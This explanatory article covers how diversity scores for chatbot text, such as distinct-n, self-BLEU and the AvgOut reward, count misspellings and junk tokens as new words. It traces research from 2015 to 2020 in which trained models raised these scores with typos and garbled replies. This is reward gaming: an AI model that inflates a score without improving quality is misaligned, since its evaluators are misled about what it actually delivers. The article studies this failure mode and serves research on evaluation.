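# Text generators that exploit diversity scores with rare or malformed words, and the role of human checks

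## What automatic diversity scores count

An automatic diversity score measures how varied a set of machine-written texts is. A program computes it without human judgement, most often by counting the different words or phrases in the texts. The program does not check spelling, so it counts a misspelled word as a new word, and a chatbot can raise its score by misspelling words. Niu and Bansal (2020) found in *AvgOut* that their own chatbot did this.

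Researchers adopted these scores because early neural chatbots tended to answer almost anything with "I don't know". They cared whether readers would find the replies varied and informative, and a count of different words is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for that. The proxy is useful as long as the count and the reader's impression rise and fall together. In metric exploitation, the automatic score rises but the quality it is meant to track does not. The term does not imply that the model intends this. Training adjusts a model in whatever direction raises the score, and misspelling words is sometimes the easiest way to raise it.

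These scores are widely used. Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025) found in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* that 13% of the papers added in 2024 to the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, had "diverse" or "diversity" in the title or abstract. They then read the papers from 2019 to mid-2024 that had either word in the title. Of these, 188 quantified diversity, using roughly 80 measures under more than 100 names.

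### Words, tokens and the long tail

The number of different words in a text is separate from the total number of running words. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use a sentence about a picnic that has 16 running words but only 14 different ones, because "the" occurs three times. Counting different words also requires decisions, such as whether to treat "They" and "they" as the same word, which Jurafsky and Martin say depends on the task.

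Most language models read and write tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. No list can hold every word, because new ones keep turning up, but a model that works with pieces can form words that were never in its training text, including words nobody has ever used. A rare token is one that seldom occurs in the training text, and it may be a valid uncommon word or an error. A malformed token is a misspelling, a broken fragment or a junk string that a competent reader would not accept as a word where it appears.

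Most of the different words in a large text collection are rare. Northeastern University's *text statistics*, a set of lecture slides, describes a collection of 336,310 documents that contains about 125.7 million words but only 508,209 different ones. "The" makes up 6.8% of the total, and the six most common words together make up about 18%. A table in University of Toronto's *Corpora and Smoothing* (2026) covers about 8,000 different words, of which 3,993 occur exactly once and only 102 occur more than a hundred times. This pattern is usually summarized by Zipf's law, which says that the second most frequent word occurs about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often as the first, and so on.

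A chatbot that relies on a few hundred common words can raise its count of different words only by using rarer ones from the tail of the frequency distribution. The tail contains both good uncommon words and errors, and because their frequencies are similar, a frequency table does not show which words are errors.

How a model reaches a rare token is a matter of probabilities. A generator writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a number *s(v)* for every token *v* in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities:

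$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{s(v)}}{\sum_{u} e^{s(u)}}$$

In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) give a formula for their chatbots that uses an exponential to compute each token's probability, and large language models still work this way. Because an exponential is never zero, every token in the vocabulary, including malformed ones, keeps some chance of appearing, though usually a tiny one. Training can raise that chance. A user can also raise it without training by turning up the "temperature", a setting that flattens the probabilities and gives unlikely tokens a larger share. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) notes that high-temperature samples often contain tokens that are not natural language.

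### Distinct-n and its relatives

The best-known diversity score is distinct-n, which Li and colleagues introduced in two versions. Distinct-1 looks at single words and distinct-2 at pairs of neighbouring words:

$$\text{distinct-1} = \frac{\text{number of different words}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

$$\text{distinct-2} = \frac{\text{number of different word pairs}}{\text{total number of word pairs}}$$

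A value near 0 means heavy repetition, and a value of 1 means that nothing occurs twice.

Papers differ in the denominator they use for distinct-2. Li and colleagues divided both counts, distinct words and distinct pairs, by the total number of words. Niu and Bansal divided distinct pairs by total pairs, as in the formula above. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) counts the pairs inside each text separately, whereas the n-gram diversity score in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) first joins all the texts into one string, which creates extra pairs where one text ends and the next begins. Estève and colleagues list a paper in which "Dist-n" is a plain count with no denominator. Dividing by words instead of pairs makes little difference for long texts but a lot for short chatbot replies. Comparing distinct-2 figures from two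 papers requires checking how each was calculated.

Other scores look at something besides the count. Self-BLEU measures overlap between outputs. It borrows BLEU, a score from machine translation that checks how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text, and it uses a generator's other outputs as the references. Identical outputs get 1 and outputs with nothing in common get 0, so here a low number means high diversity. Entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its use over different words. If word *i* makes up a share $p_i$ of the text, the entropy is

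$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

and it grows both when there are more different words and when no few of them dominate.

Another family of scores uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the average distance between the outputs' embeddings, or some variant of it. Only this family is meant to measure differences in meaning rather than wording. But *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* tried one such score, based on BERTScore, on news summaries and found that it did not separate human writing from machine writing. Scores that count letters and words are still in common use. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), for example, samples ten outputs for each prompt and computes distinct-n and self-BLEU on them.

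### Three replies about a driver

Suppose a support chatbot gives three users the same reply, "install the driver". The replies contain nine words, three of them different, so distinct-1 is 3/9, or 0.33. If two of the replies are instead misspelled as "instal the driver" and "insatll the driver", five of the nine words are different and distinct-1 rises to 0.56. The table gives the other scores for the same replies, including the competing versions of distinct-2.

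| Score | Three identical replies | Two replies misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 3/9 = 0.33 | 5/9 = 0.56 |
| Distinct-2, pairs within each reply | 2/6 = 0.33 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Distinct-2, divided by total words | 2/9 = 0.22 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| Distinct-2, replies joined into one string | 3/8 = 0.38 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Entropy of the words, in bits | 1.58 | 2.11 |
| Self-BLEU on words and pairs (lower is more diverse) | 1.00 | 0.58 |

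Every score in the table improves by a wide margin, but the text is no better for the reader and, if anything, slightly worse.

Suppose the three replies were instead "install the driver", "update the driver" and "remove the driver". These are three different instructions, and the first and last are opposites. Yet every figure in the right-hand column stays the same, because all of these scores depend only on which strings match. An embedding score might distinguish these replies from the misspelled ones, if its embedding model places "insatll" close to "install" and "remove" further off.

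Misspellings are also plentiful. Dropping one letter from "install", or swapping two neighbouring letters, gives eleven new strings, and each would count as a different word. Honest variety runs out sooner because the chatbot needs something different to say. Counting tokens instead of whole words changes the figures but doesn't remove the problem, because the program that splits text into tokens may break "insatll" into several pieces, some of which will probably be new to the set.

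### Inaccuracy, training and selection

Errors in generated text can wrongly raise a diversity score even when no one is exploiting it. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) defines a distinct-n score for its generated text and includes a sample containing the non-word "actibilative". The formula counts this ordinary generator mistake as one more different word, just as it would a real word.

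Length is a more serious source of error. By an empirical rule known as Heaps' law, a text of *N* words contains about $kN^{\beta}$ different ones, where *k* is a constant and Jurafsky and Martin give typical values of β from 0.44 to 0.56, sometimes higher. Distinct-1 divides this by *N*, which leaves $kN^{\beta-1}$. With β near one half, a text four times as long gets about half the score, however well it is written. In the textbook's round figures, Shakespeare's 884,000 words include 31,000 different ones, for a distinct-1 of 0.035. COCA, a collection of American English with 440 million words and 2 million different ones, gets 0.0045. Shakespeare's score is nearly eight times as high, but that is not a plausible measure of how much more varied his English is. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) shows that distinct scores also fall on a range of dialogue datasets, roughly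 in a straight line as the samples get longer. Li and colleagues had divided by the total to avoid favouring long sentences, but the division overcorrects and penalises longer texts.

Diversity scores can stay almost unchanged while text gets worse. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) follows text generators through repeated rounds of training on machine-written text. In one setting, distinct-2, distinct-3 and self-BLEU all changed by less than 0.024 between the starting generation and the ninth, with no consistent direction across five runs. Over the same generations, the text got 3.8 times worse on cross-perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts it.

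Nobody was trying to raise the score in these cases, and a careful researcher can allow for some of the errors, for instance by comparing only texts of equal length. When training rewards a model for raising the score, it makes many small adjustments and keeps the ones that increase the score, so it tends to find any place where the score is easier to raise than the quality. The model may then learn to repeatedly exploit an error that hardly mattered in a one-off measurement.

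Niu and Bansal argue that distinct-n is easy to exploit because it counts how many different tokens a model uses but not how often it uses each one. For example, a hundred replies of "I don't know" contain 300 words, 3 of them different, for a distinct-1 of 0.01. Adding a different junk string to each reply gives 103 different words out of 400 and raises distinct-1 to 0.26, about 26 times higher, though the replies are just as dull.

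Researchers often train several versions of a model, or generate several candidate replies, and keep whichever scores best. The model learns nothing from the score during this selection, which can only choose among existing versions or replies. But the winners will be chosen partly because of the score's mistakes, so reporting the results with the same score will make them look too good. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) named this problem "metric interference" in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, and the term covers both training and selection by the score later used for evaluation.

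Pombal and colleagues' evidence comes from machine translation. In one experiment, a model wrote 20 Chinese candidates for each English sentence, and the researchers used COMET, a neural quality score, to pick one. Compared with taking the most probable word at each step, this raised the average COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4. Two older scores, which count shared sequences of characters or words, fell by 3.5 and 4.3 points. The COMET gains were also out of proportion to human ratings. Reporting a different score from the one used for picking only partly solved the problem, because scores that resemble COMET showed similar distortions. The researchers also found that using a score to pick outputs did more damage than using it to filter training data.

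These scores measure translation quality, so the figures shouldn't be applied to diversity, though the reasoning holds whatever a score measures. One precaution is to use different scores for choosing or tuning outputs and for evaluating them. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses one fixed score only for choosing translations, reports several others, and adds human ratings for English to Japanese. Li and colleagues made a similar separation in 2015, tuning their chatbots on BLEU and using distinct-n only for reporting. Their diversity figures may well be inaccurate, but no training or tuning had directly optimized them.

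## 2015 to 2020: chatbots trained to avoid common words

In 2015, Li and colleagues set out to improve chatbots that were sequence-to-sequence models. In these models, one neural network reads the user's message and a second writes the reply token by token. Training uses millions of real messages and replies, and each example raises the probability that the model assigns to the real reply. To answer a user, the program searches for the most probable reply.

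### Why early chatbots answered "I don't know"

That search favours replies that fit almost anywhere. If 95% of the people in the training data answer "What is your name?" with one of a thousand equally common names, and 1% answer "I don't know", each name has a probability of just under 0.1%. "I don't know" is then about ten times as probable as any single name. Jiwei Li's doctoral dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), explains that dull replies resemble one another more than interesting replies do.

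The chatbot that Li and colleagues trained on film subtitles often gave stock replies. For "what is your name", its top-ranked reply was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.91 (closer to zero is more probable). "My name is Robert" was far down the list at −1.55. For "How old are you?", the list began with "I don't know" and "I'm fine", well ahead of "Twenty-five". Only 0.45% of the training sentences contained the words "I don't know", but that reply and three other stock phrases made up 32% of everything the model wrote.

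Much of the tendency toward generic replies starts with the first word. In *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2019) found that 14% of replies in the training data started with "I", compared with 72% of their chatbot's replies on the test set. After "I", the most probable continuations are mostly stock phrases. They attribute this to how training corrects the model each time a token appears in a real reply, so that a few very common tokens receive most of the corrections.

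Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, reviewed three other explanations for dull replies: too little randomness in the model, a training objective unsuited to conversation, and too little influence of the user's message on the reply. They added a fourth, overconfidence, in which the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens. They thought each of the four probably accounts for part of the problem.

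### Subtracting a language model

Li and colleagues blamed the objective. Writing *S* for the message and *T* for the reply, they replaced the search for the highest log *p*(*T*|*S*) with a search for the highest value of

$$\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$$

The first term is the usual log-probability of the reply given the message. The second comes from a language model that isn't given the message and has only learned which word sequences are common. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. At λ = 0 the chatbot is unchanged. At λ = 1 the expression measures how much more probable the reply becomes once the message is known, a quantity related to mutual information. "I don't know" is about equally probable after any message, so it gets a low score.

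A language model gives high probability to well-formed text as well as to common text, so subtracting its score penalises fluent replies as well as dull ones. Li and colleagues therefore call the second term an "anti-language model". In theory, this does no harm while λ is below 1, because a garbled reply should lose more on the first term than it gains on the second. But they reported that the model tended to pick ungrammatical replies that the first term had not penalised.

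Some invented figures show how that can happen. The table uses base-10 logarithms, so −2 means a probability of one in a hundred.

| Reply to "What is your name?" | Log-probability given the message | Log-probability without it | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| "My name is Robert" | −3 | −5 | −3 | −0.5 |
| "Robert name is is", rated correctly | −10 | −10 | −10 | −5 |
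| "Robert name is is", overrated by the chatbot | −5 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

With the penalty on, the name scores higher than the dull reply, as intended. The garbled reply scores lowest as long as both models give it the same low probability. But if the chatbot gives it too high a probability, the garbled reply scores highest. The same mistake would make no difference without the penalty (λ = 0). Such mistakes have many chances to affect the result, because Li and colleagues kept 200 unfinished replies at each step and considered 200 ways to continue each, or 40,000 candidates per word.

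Their remedy was to apply the penalty only to the first few words of the reply:

$$\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{\gamma} \log p(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

Here $t_k$ is the *k*-th word and γ is the number of words the penalty covers. They gave two reasons for penalizing only the first words. These words largely determine the rest of the sentence, so penalizing them increases variety the most. Ungrammatical passages also tended to come late, especially in long replies, where the user's message has less influence. Reducing the penalty gradually worked no better than stopping it abruptly.

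Li and colleagues trained their models in the ordinary way and used the new formula only when generating replies, partly so that they could adjust λ without retraining. Nakamura, Sudoh and colleagues (2018) later reimplemented the method and noted in *Another Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Dialogue Generation* that it did not improve diversity when they used it during training.

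Li and colleagues also built a version that avoids the anti-language model. The ordinary chatbot produces a long list of candidate replies and estimates how probable each one is given the user's message. Another model, trained to predict messages from replies, estimates how probable the user's message is given each reply. The program then reorders the list using both estimates. "I don't know" could follow almost any message, so the second estimate is low and the reply drops down the list. Most of the candidates are grammatical because they come from the ordinary chatbot.

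The backwards model has its own weakness as a training signal. The team behind Microsoft's chatbot *DialoGPT* (2019) reordered replies in the same way, then tried using the backwards probability as a reward in reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily, but training easily produced a model that repeated the user's message, because a copy of a message predicts it better than any other reply does.

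### Scores and human judgements for the 2015 chatbots

On film subtitles, the anti-language-model version raised distinct-1 from 0.0056 to 0.0184 and BLEU from 1.28 to 1.74, while the reordering version reached only 0.0103 and 1.44. *Teaching Machines to Converse* reports different figures for what it describes as the same comparison. In its figures, the anti-language model raises the ordinary chatbot's distinct-1 from 0.0420 to 0.0674, and reordering raises it to 0.0758. Both versions increase distinct-1 in both sets of figures, but the anti-language model more than triples it in the first set and raises it by only 60% in the second, where reordering scores higher.

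For Twitter, Li and colleagues compared their chatbots with two older systems that treat replying as a kind of translation and build replies from phrases. They also asked crowd workers to compare pairs of replies to 1,000 messages, with five judges for each pair. The last column of the table gives the average margin by which the judges preferred the reordering version.

| System | Distinct-1 | BLEU | Margin in favour of reordering |
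|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.023 | 4.31 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary chatbot, most probable word at each step | 0.032 | 4.51 | 0.08 |
| Anti-language model | 0.033 | 4.86 | not tested |
| Reordering with a backwards model | 0.051 | 5.22 | – |
| Phrase-based system | 0.098 | 3.60 | 0.29 |
| Phrase-based system with neural reordering | 0.101 | 4.44 | 0.28 |

The two phrase-based systems have the highest distinct-1, about twice that of the best neural chatbot, but they lost to it by the widest margins. Li and colleagues point out that people preferred their chatbot even though the older systems used a greater variety of words. So even in the first paper to use distinct-n, the score ranked some systems very differently from human readers, although nobody had trained any of the systems to raise it.

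The human comparison is weaker evidence about the method. Li and colleagues told the judges to prefer replies that were specific to the message over generic ones, the quality the method was built to increase. In a separate test without that instruction, seven judges rated each reply from the reordering version, which averaged 3.84 out of 5, but they rated no other system. No judge saw the anti-language-model version, which had produced the largest gain on subtitles and the ungrammatical replies.

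Later comparisons were less favourable. Jiang and colleagues reimplemented both versions and asked crowd workers to compare them with their own chatbot on 1,000 Twitter conversations. The workers preferred the new chatbot to the anti-language model by 51% to 19%, and to the reordering version by 62% to 21%. They preferred it to an ordinary chatbot by only 39% to 22%. Jiang and colleagues quote an anti-language-model reply, "come on . come on go back to you", as an example of the grammatical errors the penalty can cause. They attribute the reordering version's poor results to its backwards model, which had to predict two turns of conversation from a single reply. *Learning from Perturbations* (2021) also remarks that the mutual-information objective often failed to make replies more informative or engaging.

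Li and colleagues also noted in a footnote that adding a penalty for overlap between replies made the words more varied but not the meanings. For example, the chatbot could now produce "I haven't a clue" as well as "I don't know".

### Giving rare tokens more weight in training

Nakamura and colleagues moved the push towards uncommon words into training itself. In ordinary training, the loss at each position is −log *p*(*c*), where *c* is the token that the human writer actually used, and training adjusts the model to make this loss smaller. Their inverse token frequency loss multiplies it by a weight:

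$$L = -w_c \log p(c), \qquad w_c = \frac{1}{\text{freq}(c)^{\lambda}}$$

Here freq(*c*) is the number of times the token occurs in the training data. This λ is unrelated to the one in the 2015 formula. At λ = 0 every token has the same weight, and higher values favour rare tokens more strongly.

They settled on λ = 0.4. In their subtitle data, "it" occurs 383,979 times and gets a weight of 0.00584, "cupboard" occurs 186 times and gets 0.124, and "planetarium" occurs 46 times and gets 0.216. The word fragment "ebulon" occurs 29 times and gets 0.260, about 45 times the weight of "it". The weight depends only on the count, so a misspelling that had its own token and occurred 46 times would get the same weight as "planetarium".

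Two features of the method keep this from turning the output into junk straight away. First, common tokens still dominate training. A token's total contribution is its weight times its number of occurrences in the data set. By that measure, "it" still counts about 300 times as much as "ebulon", compared with about 13,000 times under the ordinary loss. Second, the weight applies only to tokens that people wrote, in the places where they wrote them, so training does not reward the model for inserting "ebulon" where the human writer used something else. The model learns to copy people's rare words more faithfully, including their errors, but its diversity score is never used as a reward.

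Diversity scores rose sharply. On subtitles, distinct-1, given here as a percentage, rose from 1.43 for the ordinary model to 7.56, close to the 8.68 of human replies, while BLEU-1 (the share of single words that match the reference reply) fell only from 13.3 to 12.9. On English Twitter, distinct-1 rose from 1.25 to 7.67, but BLEU-1 fell further, from 10.6 to 7.5. On Japanese Twitter, distinct-1 rose from 7.83 to 16.8, slightly above the 16.2 of human replies.

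That Japanese result does not mean the chatbot was more varied than people, because distinct-1 favours shorter text and the chatbot's replies averaged 8.27 tokens, against 10.9 for the human ones. By Heaps' law with β = 0.5, human replies cut to the chatbot's length would score about 18.6. The chatbot also scored well below people on distinct-2, with 54.3 against 71.0, so it combined its tokens in fewer ways.

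The sample replies are mixed. To a tweet about a trip to Iceland, the model answered "yes! iceland is awesome :)", which is livelier than the ordinary chatbot's "i'll be back in december!" To a tweet about computer memory, it wrote of a "chromebook7 connector, laptop router, hdmi cables". These words are rare and roughly on topic, but together they make no sense. Nakamura and colleagues judged that the replies had no serious grammatical problems while λ stayed below 0.7. They did not test this with a human evaluation, which they left for future work, noting that BLEU is poorly suited to dialogue.

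*WriterForcing* (Gupta, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, 2019) did test a model trained with this loss on human readers. The model wrote the last sentence of five-sentence stories, and the loss was combined with a method that directs the model towards key phrases in the story. Its distinct-1 score was 0.068, against 0.026 for an earlier story model. Three annotators compared the two models' endings for 50 stories, and each model won 25. The annotators often chose the new endings as more interesting but marked them down about as often for losing touch with the story. One otherwise good ending lost credit for the stray token "catnip". The sample was small, but it showed no overall preference for the model with 2.6 times the distinct-1 score.

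### How hard to push, and where

The results are worse when a chatbot is pushed towards rare words during generation, with nothing to tie those words to places where people used them. In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues gave each word a bonus based on its rarity and varied the size of the bonus. With no bonus, the chatbot answered "I'm studying law at the moment" with "That sounds like a lot of fun!" A moderate bonus of 3 added a sensible follow-up question. At 7 the reply was "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test". At 10 it began "Oh wow! Merna jean isa paino yi hao hui" and continued with what look like Indonesian words. Average word rarity had risen from 17% to 72% of the maximum. Most of these strings may be valid words in some language, but a reader would take them for junk in this reply.

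See and colleagues also tried a gentler method. They labelled the training replies by average word rarity, then asked the model for replies at a chosen level. This moved rarity only between about 17% and 24%, and all the sample replies were appropriate. They found that the direct bonus for rare words began to produce nonsense at different settings for different messages, so no single setting is safe for all of them.

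The frequency-aware loss of Jiang and colleagues is similar to the inverse token frequency loss, but milder. It counts how often the chatbot itself uses each token and lowers the token's weight in proportion. The most used token gets a weight of zero before rescaling, a token used half as often gets 0.5, and one used a hundredth as often gets 0.99. Rarer tokens all get nearly the same weight, so a very rare misspelling has almost no advantage over a moderately common word. The model's vocabulary was also limited to the 25,000 most frequent tokens, which excluded most rare errors. People preferred this chatbot to an ordinary one by 39% to 22%. However, Jiang and colleagues used distinct-1 to decide when to stop training, so their reported distinct-1 scores partly reflect selection by the same measure.

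In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues at Facebook (2019; a different Li) penalised a token only when their chatbot used it more often than people do. The penalty vanished once the chatbot's rate fell to the human rate, so training did not push it lower. This cut the overuse of common tokens by 9 percentage points, to the human level. Other measures worsened slightly, but people preferred the resulting chatbot for a long conversation.

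### When more weight lowered the score

All these methods favour rare tokens on the assumption that this makes the output more varied. Ueyama and Kano (2020), in *Diverse dialogue generation with context dependent dynamic loss function*, tested the inverse token frequency loss at several strengths on a million Twitter exchanges in each of two languages. They compared it with their own variant, which sets the weight by the frequency of a pair of neighbouring tokens instead of a single token. A common word then gets a high weight where it begins an unusual phrase. The table gives distinct-1 in percent.

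| λ | Japanese, single tokens | Japanese, pairs | English, single tokens | English, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary loss) | 1.376 | 1.376 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 0.2 | 1.303 | 3.265 | 0.117 | 0.118 |
| 0.4 | 0.524 | 1.401 | 0.097 | 0.169 |
| 0.6 | 0.245 | 2.001 | 0.085 | 0.092 |
| 0.8 | 0.155 | 2.039 | 0.068 | 0.118 |

On the Japanese data, every increase in single-token weighting lowered distinct-1, which fell to about a ninth of its starting value at λ = 0.8. On the English data, a light weighting raised the score, but heavier weightings returned it to its starting value. Yet Nakamura and colleagues had more than doubled distinct-1 on Japanese Twitter data with the same formula and λ = 0.4. The two studies differ in network type and amount of training data, among other things, and Ueyama and Kano do not discuss the fall in their Japanese score.

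The lowest figures are also suspiciously low. The test set had 1,024 exchanges, and at λ = 0.8 the Japanese replies averaged 6.35 tokens, so a distinct-1 of 0.155% would mean that all those replies together used about ten different tokens. Either the model gave nearly the same reply every time, or the score was not calculated as the paper describes.

This kind of collapse is possible because replies can use rare words without being varied. A chatbot that gives the same one-word reply every time gets a very low distinct-1 score, whether the word is "yes" or "ebulon". To raise the score, a model has to use different rare tokens in different replies, which the single-token loss doesn't require.

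Ueyama and Kano then asked five people to rank three models' replies to 100 tweets in each language: the ordinary model, the single-token model at λ = 0.4 and the pair-weighted model at λ = 0.2. The pair-weighted model came first in both languages for coherence and for richness, defined as how willing the raters would be to talk to the system again. Its average coherence ranks were 1.79 in Japanese and 1.87 in English, where 1 is best and 3 is worst. It also had the highest distinct-1 of the three, which matched the raters' preference for it.

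Distinct-1 and the raters disagreed about the other two models in both languages. In Japanese, single-token weighting cut distinct-1 by more than half, yet the raters ranked that model slightly above the ordinary one for coherence, at 2.07 against 2.13 (lower is better). In English, it raised distinct-1 by about 40%, but they ranked it slightly below, at 2.10 against 2.03. In the paper's summary, the single-token model is second overall, but it came second only in Japanese. The gaps in the raters' rankings are small enough to be chance. Still, rewarding rare tokens did not reliably raise distinct-1, and where it did, the raters saw no improvement unless the weighting also took account of the neighbouring word.

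## 2020: a chatbot that raised its diversity score with typos

Niu and Bansal built several chatbots that, unlike those described so far, were trained to raise a diversity score. They reported that this training sometimes produced misspelled words. Their paper, *AvgOut*, appeared in April 2020 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence.

The chatbots answered technical questions and were trained on the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a million two-person conversations from chat logs in which people help one another with the Ubuntu operating system. The same two researchers had already used this corpus in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018), which tested how chatbots trained on it react to altered user messages, for example ones with swapped words or added grammar errors.

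### A running average of the chatbot's word choices

Some earlier researchers had written a list of dull replies by hand and trained the chatbot to avoid them. Niu and Bansal objected that such a list stays fixed while the chatbot changes, so a chatbot trained to avoid one set of stock phrases may start repeating another. They also pointed out that even an unusual word becomes dull if it appears in every reply. They therefore wanted a measure that tracks the chatbot's output during training.

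Niu and Bansal averaged the chatbot's token probabilities over all the positions in a batch of training examples. The result, *D′*, is a list with one number per token, and the numbers add up to 1. If the entry for "the" is 0.05, the chatbot gave "the" an average chance of 5% at each position. A single batch may be untypical, so they also kept a running average, *D*, and updated it after every batch:

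$$D \leftarrow 0.01\,D' + 0.99\,D$$

Each new batch counts for only 1% of *D*, so if the chatbot's output suddenly changes, *D* takes about 69 batches to move halfway to the new values.

Like the frequency-aware loss of Jiang and colleagues, *D* reflects the chatbot's behavior rather than how often people use a word. It also records how often each token appears, which distinct-n ignores. But each string has its own entry, and nothing in *D* links "insatll" to "install".

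Niu and Bansal also mention that a good reply made of common words in an unusual combination scores poorly, because *D* covers only single tokens. Tracking pairs would require an entry for every possible pair, or 400 million for a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, and they lacked the computing resources to try it.

### Four chatbots trained with the measure

Their first model, MinAvgOut, adds a diversity term to the ordinary training loss. The term comes from multiplying each token's entry in *D* by its entry in *D′* and adding up the products:

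$$B_c = 1 - \sum_v D(v)\,D'(v)$$

$$L = L_{\text{ML}} - \alpha B_c$$

Here $L_{\text{ML}}$ is the ordinary training loss, or likelihood loss, and α is 100. When *D* and *D′* are alike, the sum is the chance that two tokens drawn at random from the chatbot's average output are the same. Training can lower it by moving probability away from tokens that have been common for a while. Niu and Bansal note that this discourages the chatbot from using even the words in the human reply, so the likelihood loss has to counteract it. They relate the idea to work by Jiang and de Rijke, who had proposed penalising overconfidence but had not built a model that did so.

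The second model uses reinforcement learning. During training the chatbot writes a reply by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a formula turns the finished reply into a reward:

$$R = 1 - \frac{D(t_1) + D(t_2) + \dots + D(t_n)}{\text{number of different tokens in the reply}}$$

The tokens of the reply are $t_1$ to $t_n$. Dividing by the number of different tokens discourages repetition such as "I don't don't know", because a repeated token adds to the top of the fraction but not to the bottom. The full loss is

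$$L = L_{\text{ML}} - \beta\,(R - R_b)\,\log p(\text{sampled reply})$$

where β is 100 and $R_b$ is a running average of earlier rewards. Training makes a reply more probable if its reward is above that average and less probable if it is below.

In 2018, Niu and Bansal used another reward to discourage dull replies. They picked an unrelated message at random and gave the chatbot a high reward if its reply would be improbable after that message. A garbled reply is improbable after any message, so this reward had much the same weakness as the anti-language model of 2015. The reward in *AvgOut* depends only on how common each token is and how many different tokens the reply contains.

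A third model, the hybrid, combines the MinAvgOut term with the reinforcement learning term and gives each a weight of 50.

The fourth model, LFT (for "label fine-tuning"), has no such pressure towards rare tokens. Niu and Bansal had developed the method for *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data* (2018), where a number attached to the user's message set how polite the chatbot's answer should be. In *AvgOut*, the number represents diversity. During training it is the human reply's diversity score, so the chatbot learns what high-scoring and low-scoring replies look like. When the chatbot is in use, the operator picks the number. LFT can still learn misspellings from people's replies, but its loss does not reward it for writing more of them than people do.

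Niu and Bansal set the number to 0.015 for their tests because it gave a good balance of coherence and diversity. The value is puzzling because most ordinary replies score close to 1 under the reward formula, and Niu and Bansal do not explain what scale the 0.015 is on.

### What a misspelling earns

To illustrate the reward, Niu and Bansal use a four-token reply whose tokens have *D* values of 0.05, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01:

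$$R = 1 - \frac{0.05 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.01}{4} = 0.91$$

The other rows of the table show the same formula applied to altered versions of this reply, assuming that any misspelling or junk token has a *D* value of 0.0001.

| Version of the reply | Sum of *D* values | Different tokens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 4 | 0.910 |
| 0.2 word misspelled | 0.1601 | 4 | 0.960 |
| 0.01 word misspelled | 0.3501 | 4 | 0.912 |
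| Junk token added at the end | 0.3601 | 5 | 0.928 |
| 0.05 word repeated | 0.41 | 4 | 0.898 |
| 0.05 word repeated with a misspelling | 0.3601 | 5 | 0.928 |

Misspelling the most common word raises the reward from 0.91 to 0.96. Replacing it with an equally rare, correctly spelled word would have the same effect. The last two rows show that a misspelling also bypasses the guard against repetition, because the second copy of the word counts as a different token.

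With β at 100, an increase of 0.05 is large. If the running average is 0.91, the version with a reward of 0.96 enters the loss with a weight of 100 × 0.05 = 5, whereas each human reply has a weight of 1. Real differences would be smaller, because replies are longer and hardly any word makes up a fifth of a chatbot's output. In a reply of ten different words, misspelling one with a *D* value of 0.05, roughly that of "the", raises the reward by 0.005. Misspelling a technical term with a value of 0.001 raises it by only 0.0001, so the formula rewards misspelling the most common words about fifty times as much.

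MinAvgOut has the same weakness. If a word makes up 0.05 of the output in both *D* and *D′*, it contributes 0.05², or 0.0025, to the sum that training tries to lower. If the chatbot instead uses two spellings of the word equally often, they contribute 0.000625 each, or 0.00125 together, which is half the original amount. Counting how often each token occurs doesn't prevent this, because the program treats the two spellings as unrelated words.

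The measure limits how much a chatbot can gain from a single misspelling. As the chatbot uses the misspelling more, the word's *D* value rises and the advantage shrinks. A chatbot would gain more from many different misspellings, each used occasionally, than from one used all the time.

### Why a typo is the cheapest rare token

Many rare tokens would earn the same reward as a typo, but the likelihood loss makes some of them easier to use than others. Niu and Bansal did not examine this, so what follows is inferred from their formulas.

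Suppose that at some point in a sentence, people write "install" 99 times in 100 and "instal" once, and the chatbot has learned these proportions. The reward now pushes it to move one percentage point of probability from "install" to something rarer. Moving that point to "instal" raises the average likelihood loss at this position by about 0.003. Moving it to "planetarium", which nobody has ever written there, raises the loss by about 0.010, or three times as much. Both changes increase the loss when people wrote "install", but the typo partly offsets this by reducing the loss in the one case in a hundred where someone wrote "instal".

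A correct alternative that people used as often as the typo in the same place would carry no greater penalty. But many common words, such as "the" and "you", have no good uncommon synonym, although people do mistype them. A different word may also change the meaning or need a different continuation, while the rest of the sentence can follow "instal" just as it would follow "install".

Reinforcement learning also favors the typo, because the formula can only reward tokens the chatbot has sampled, and the chatbot is more likely to sample tokens that people have used in similar places.

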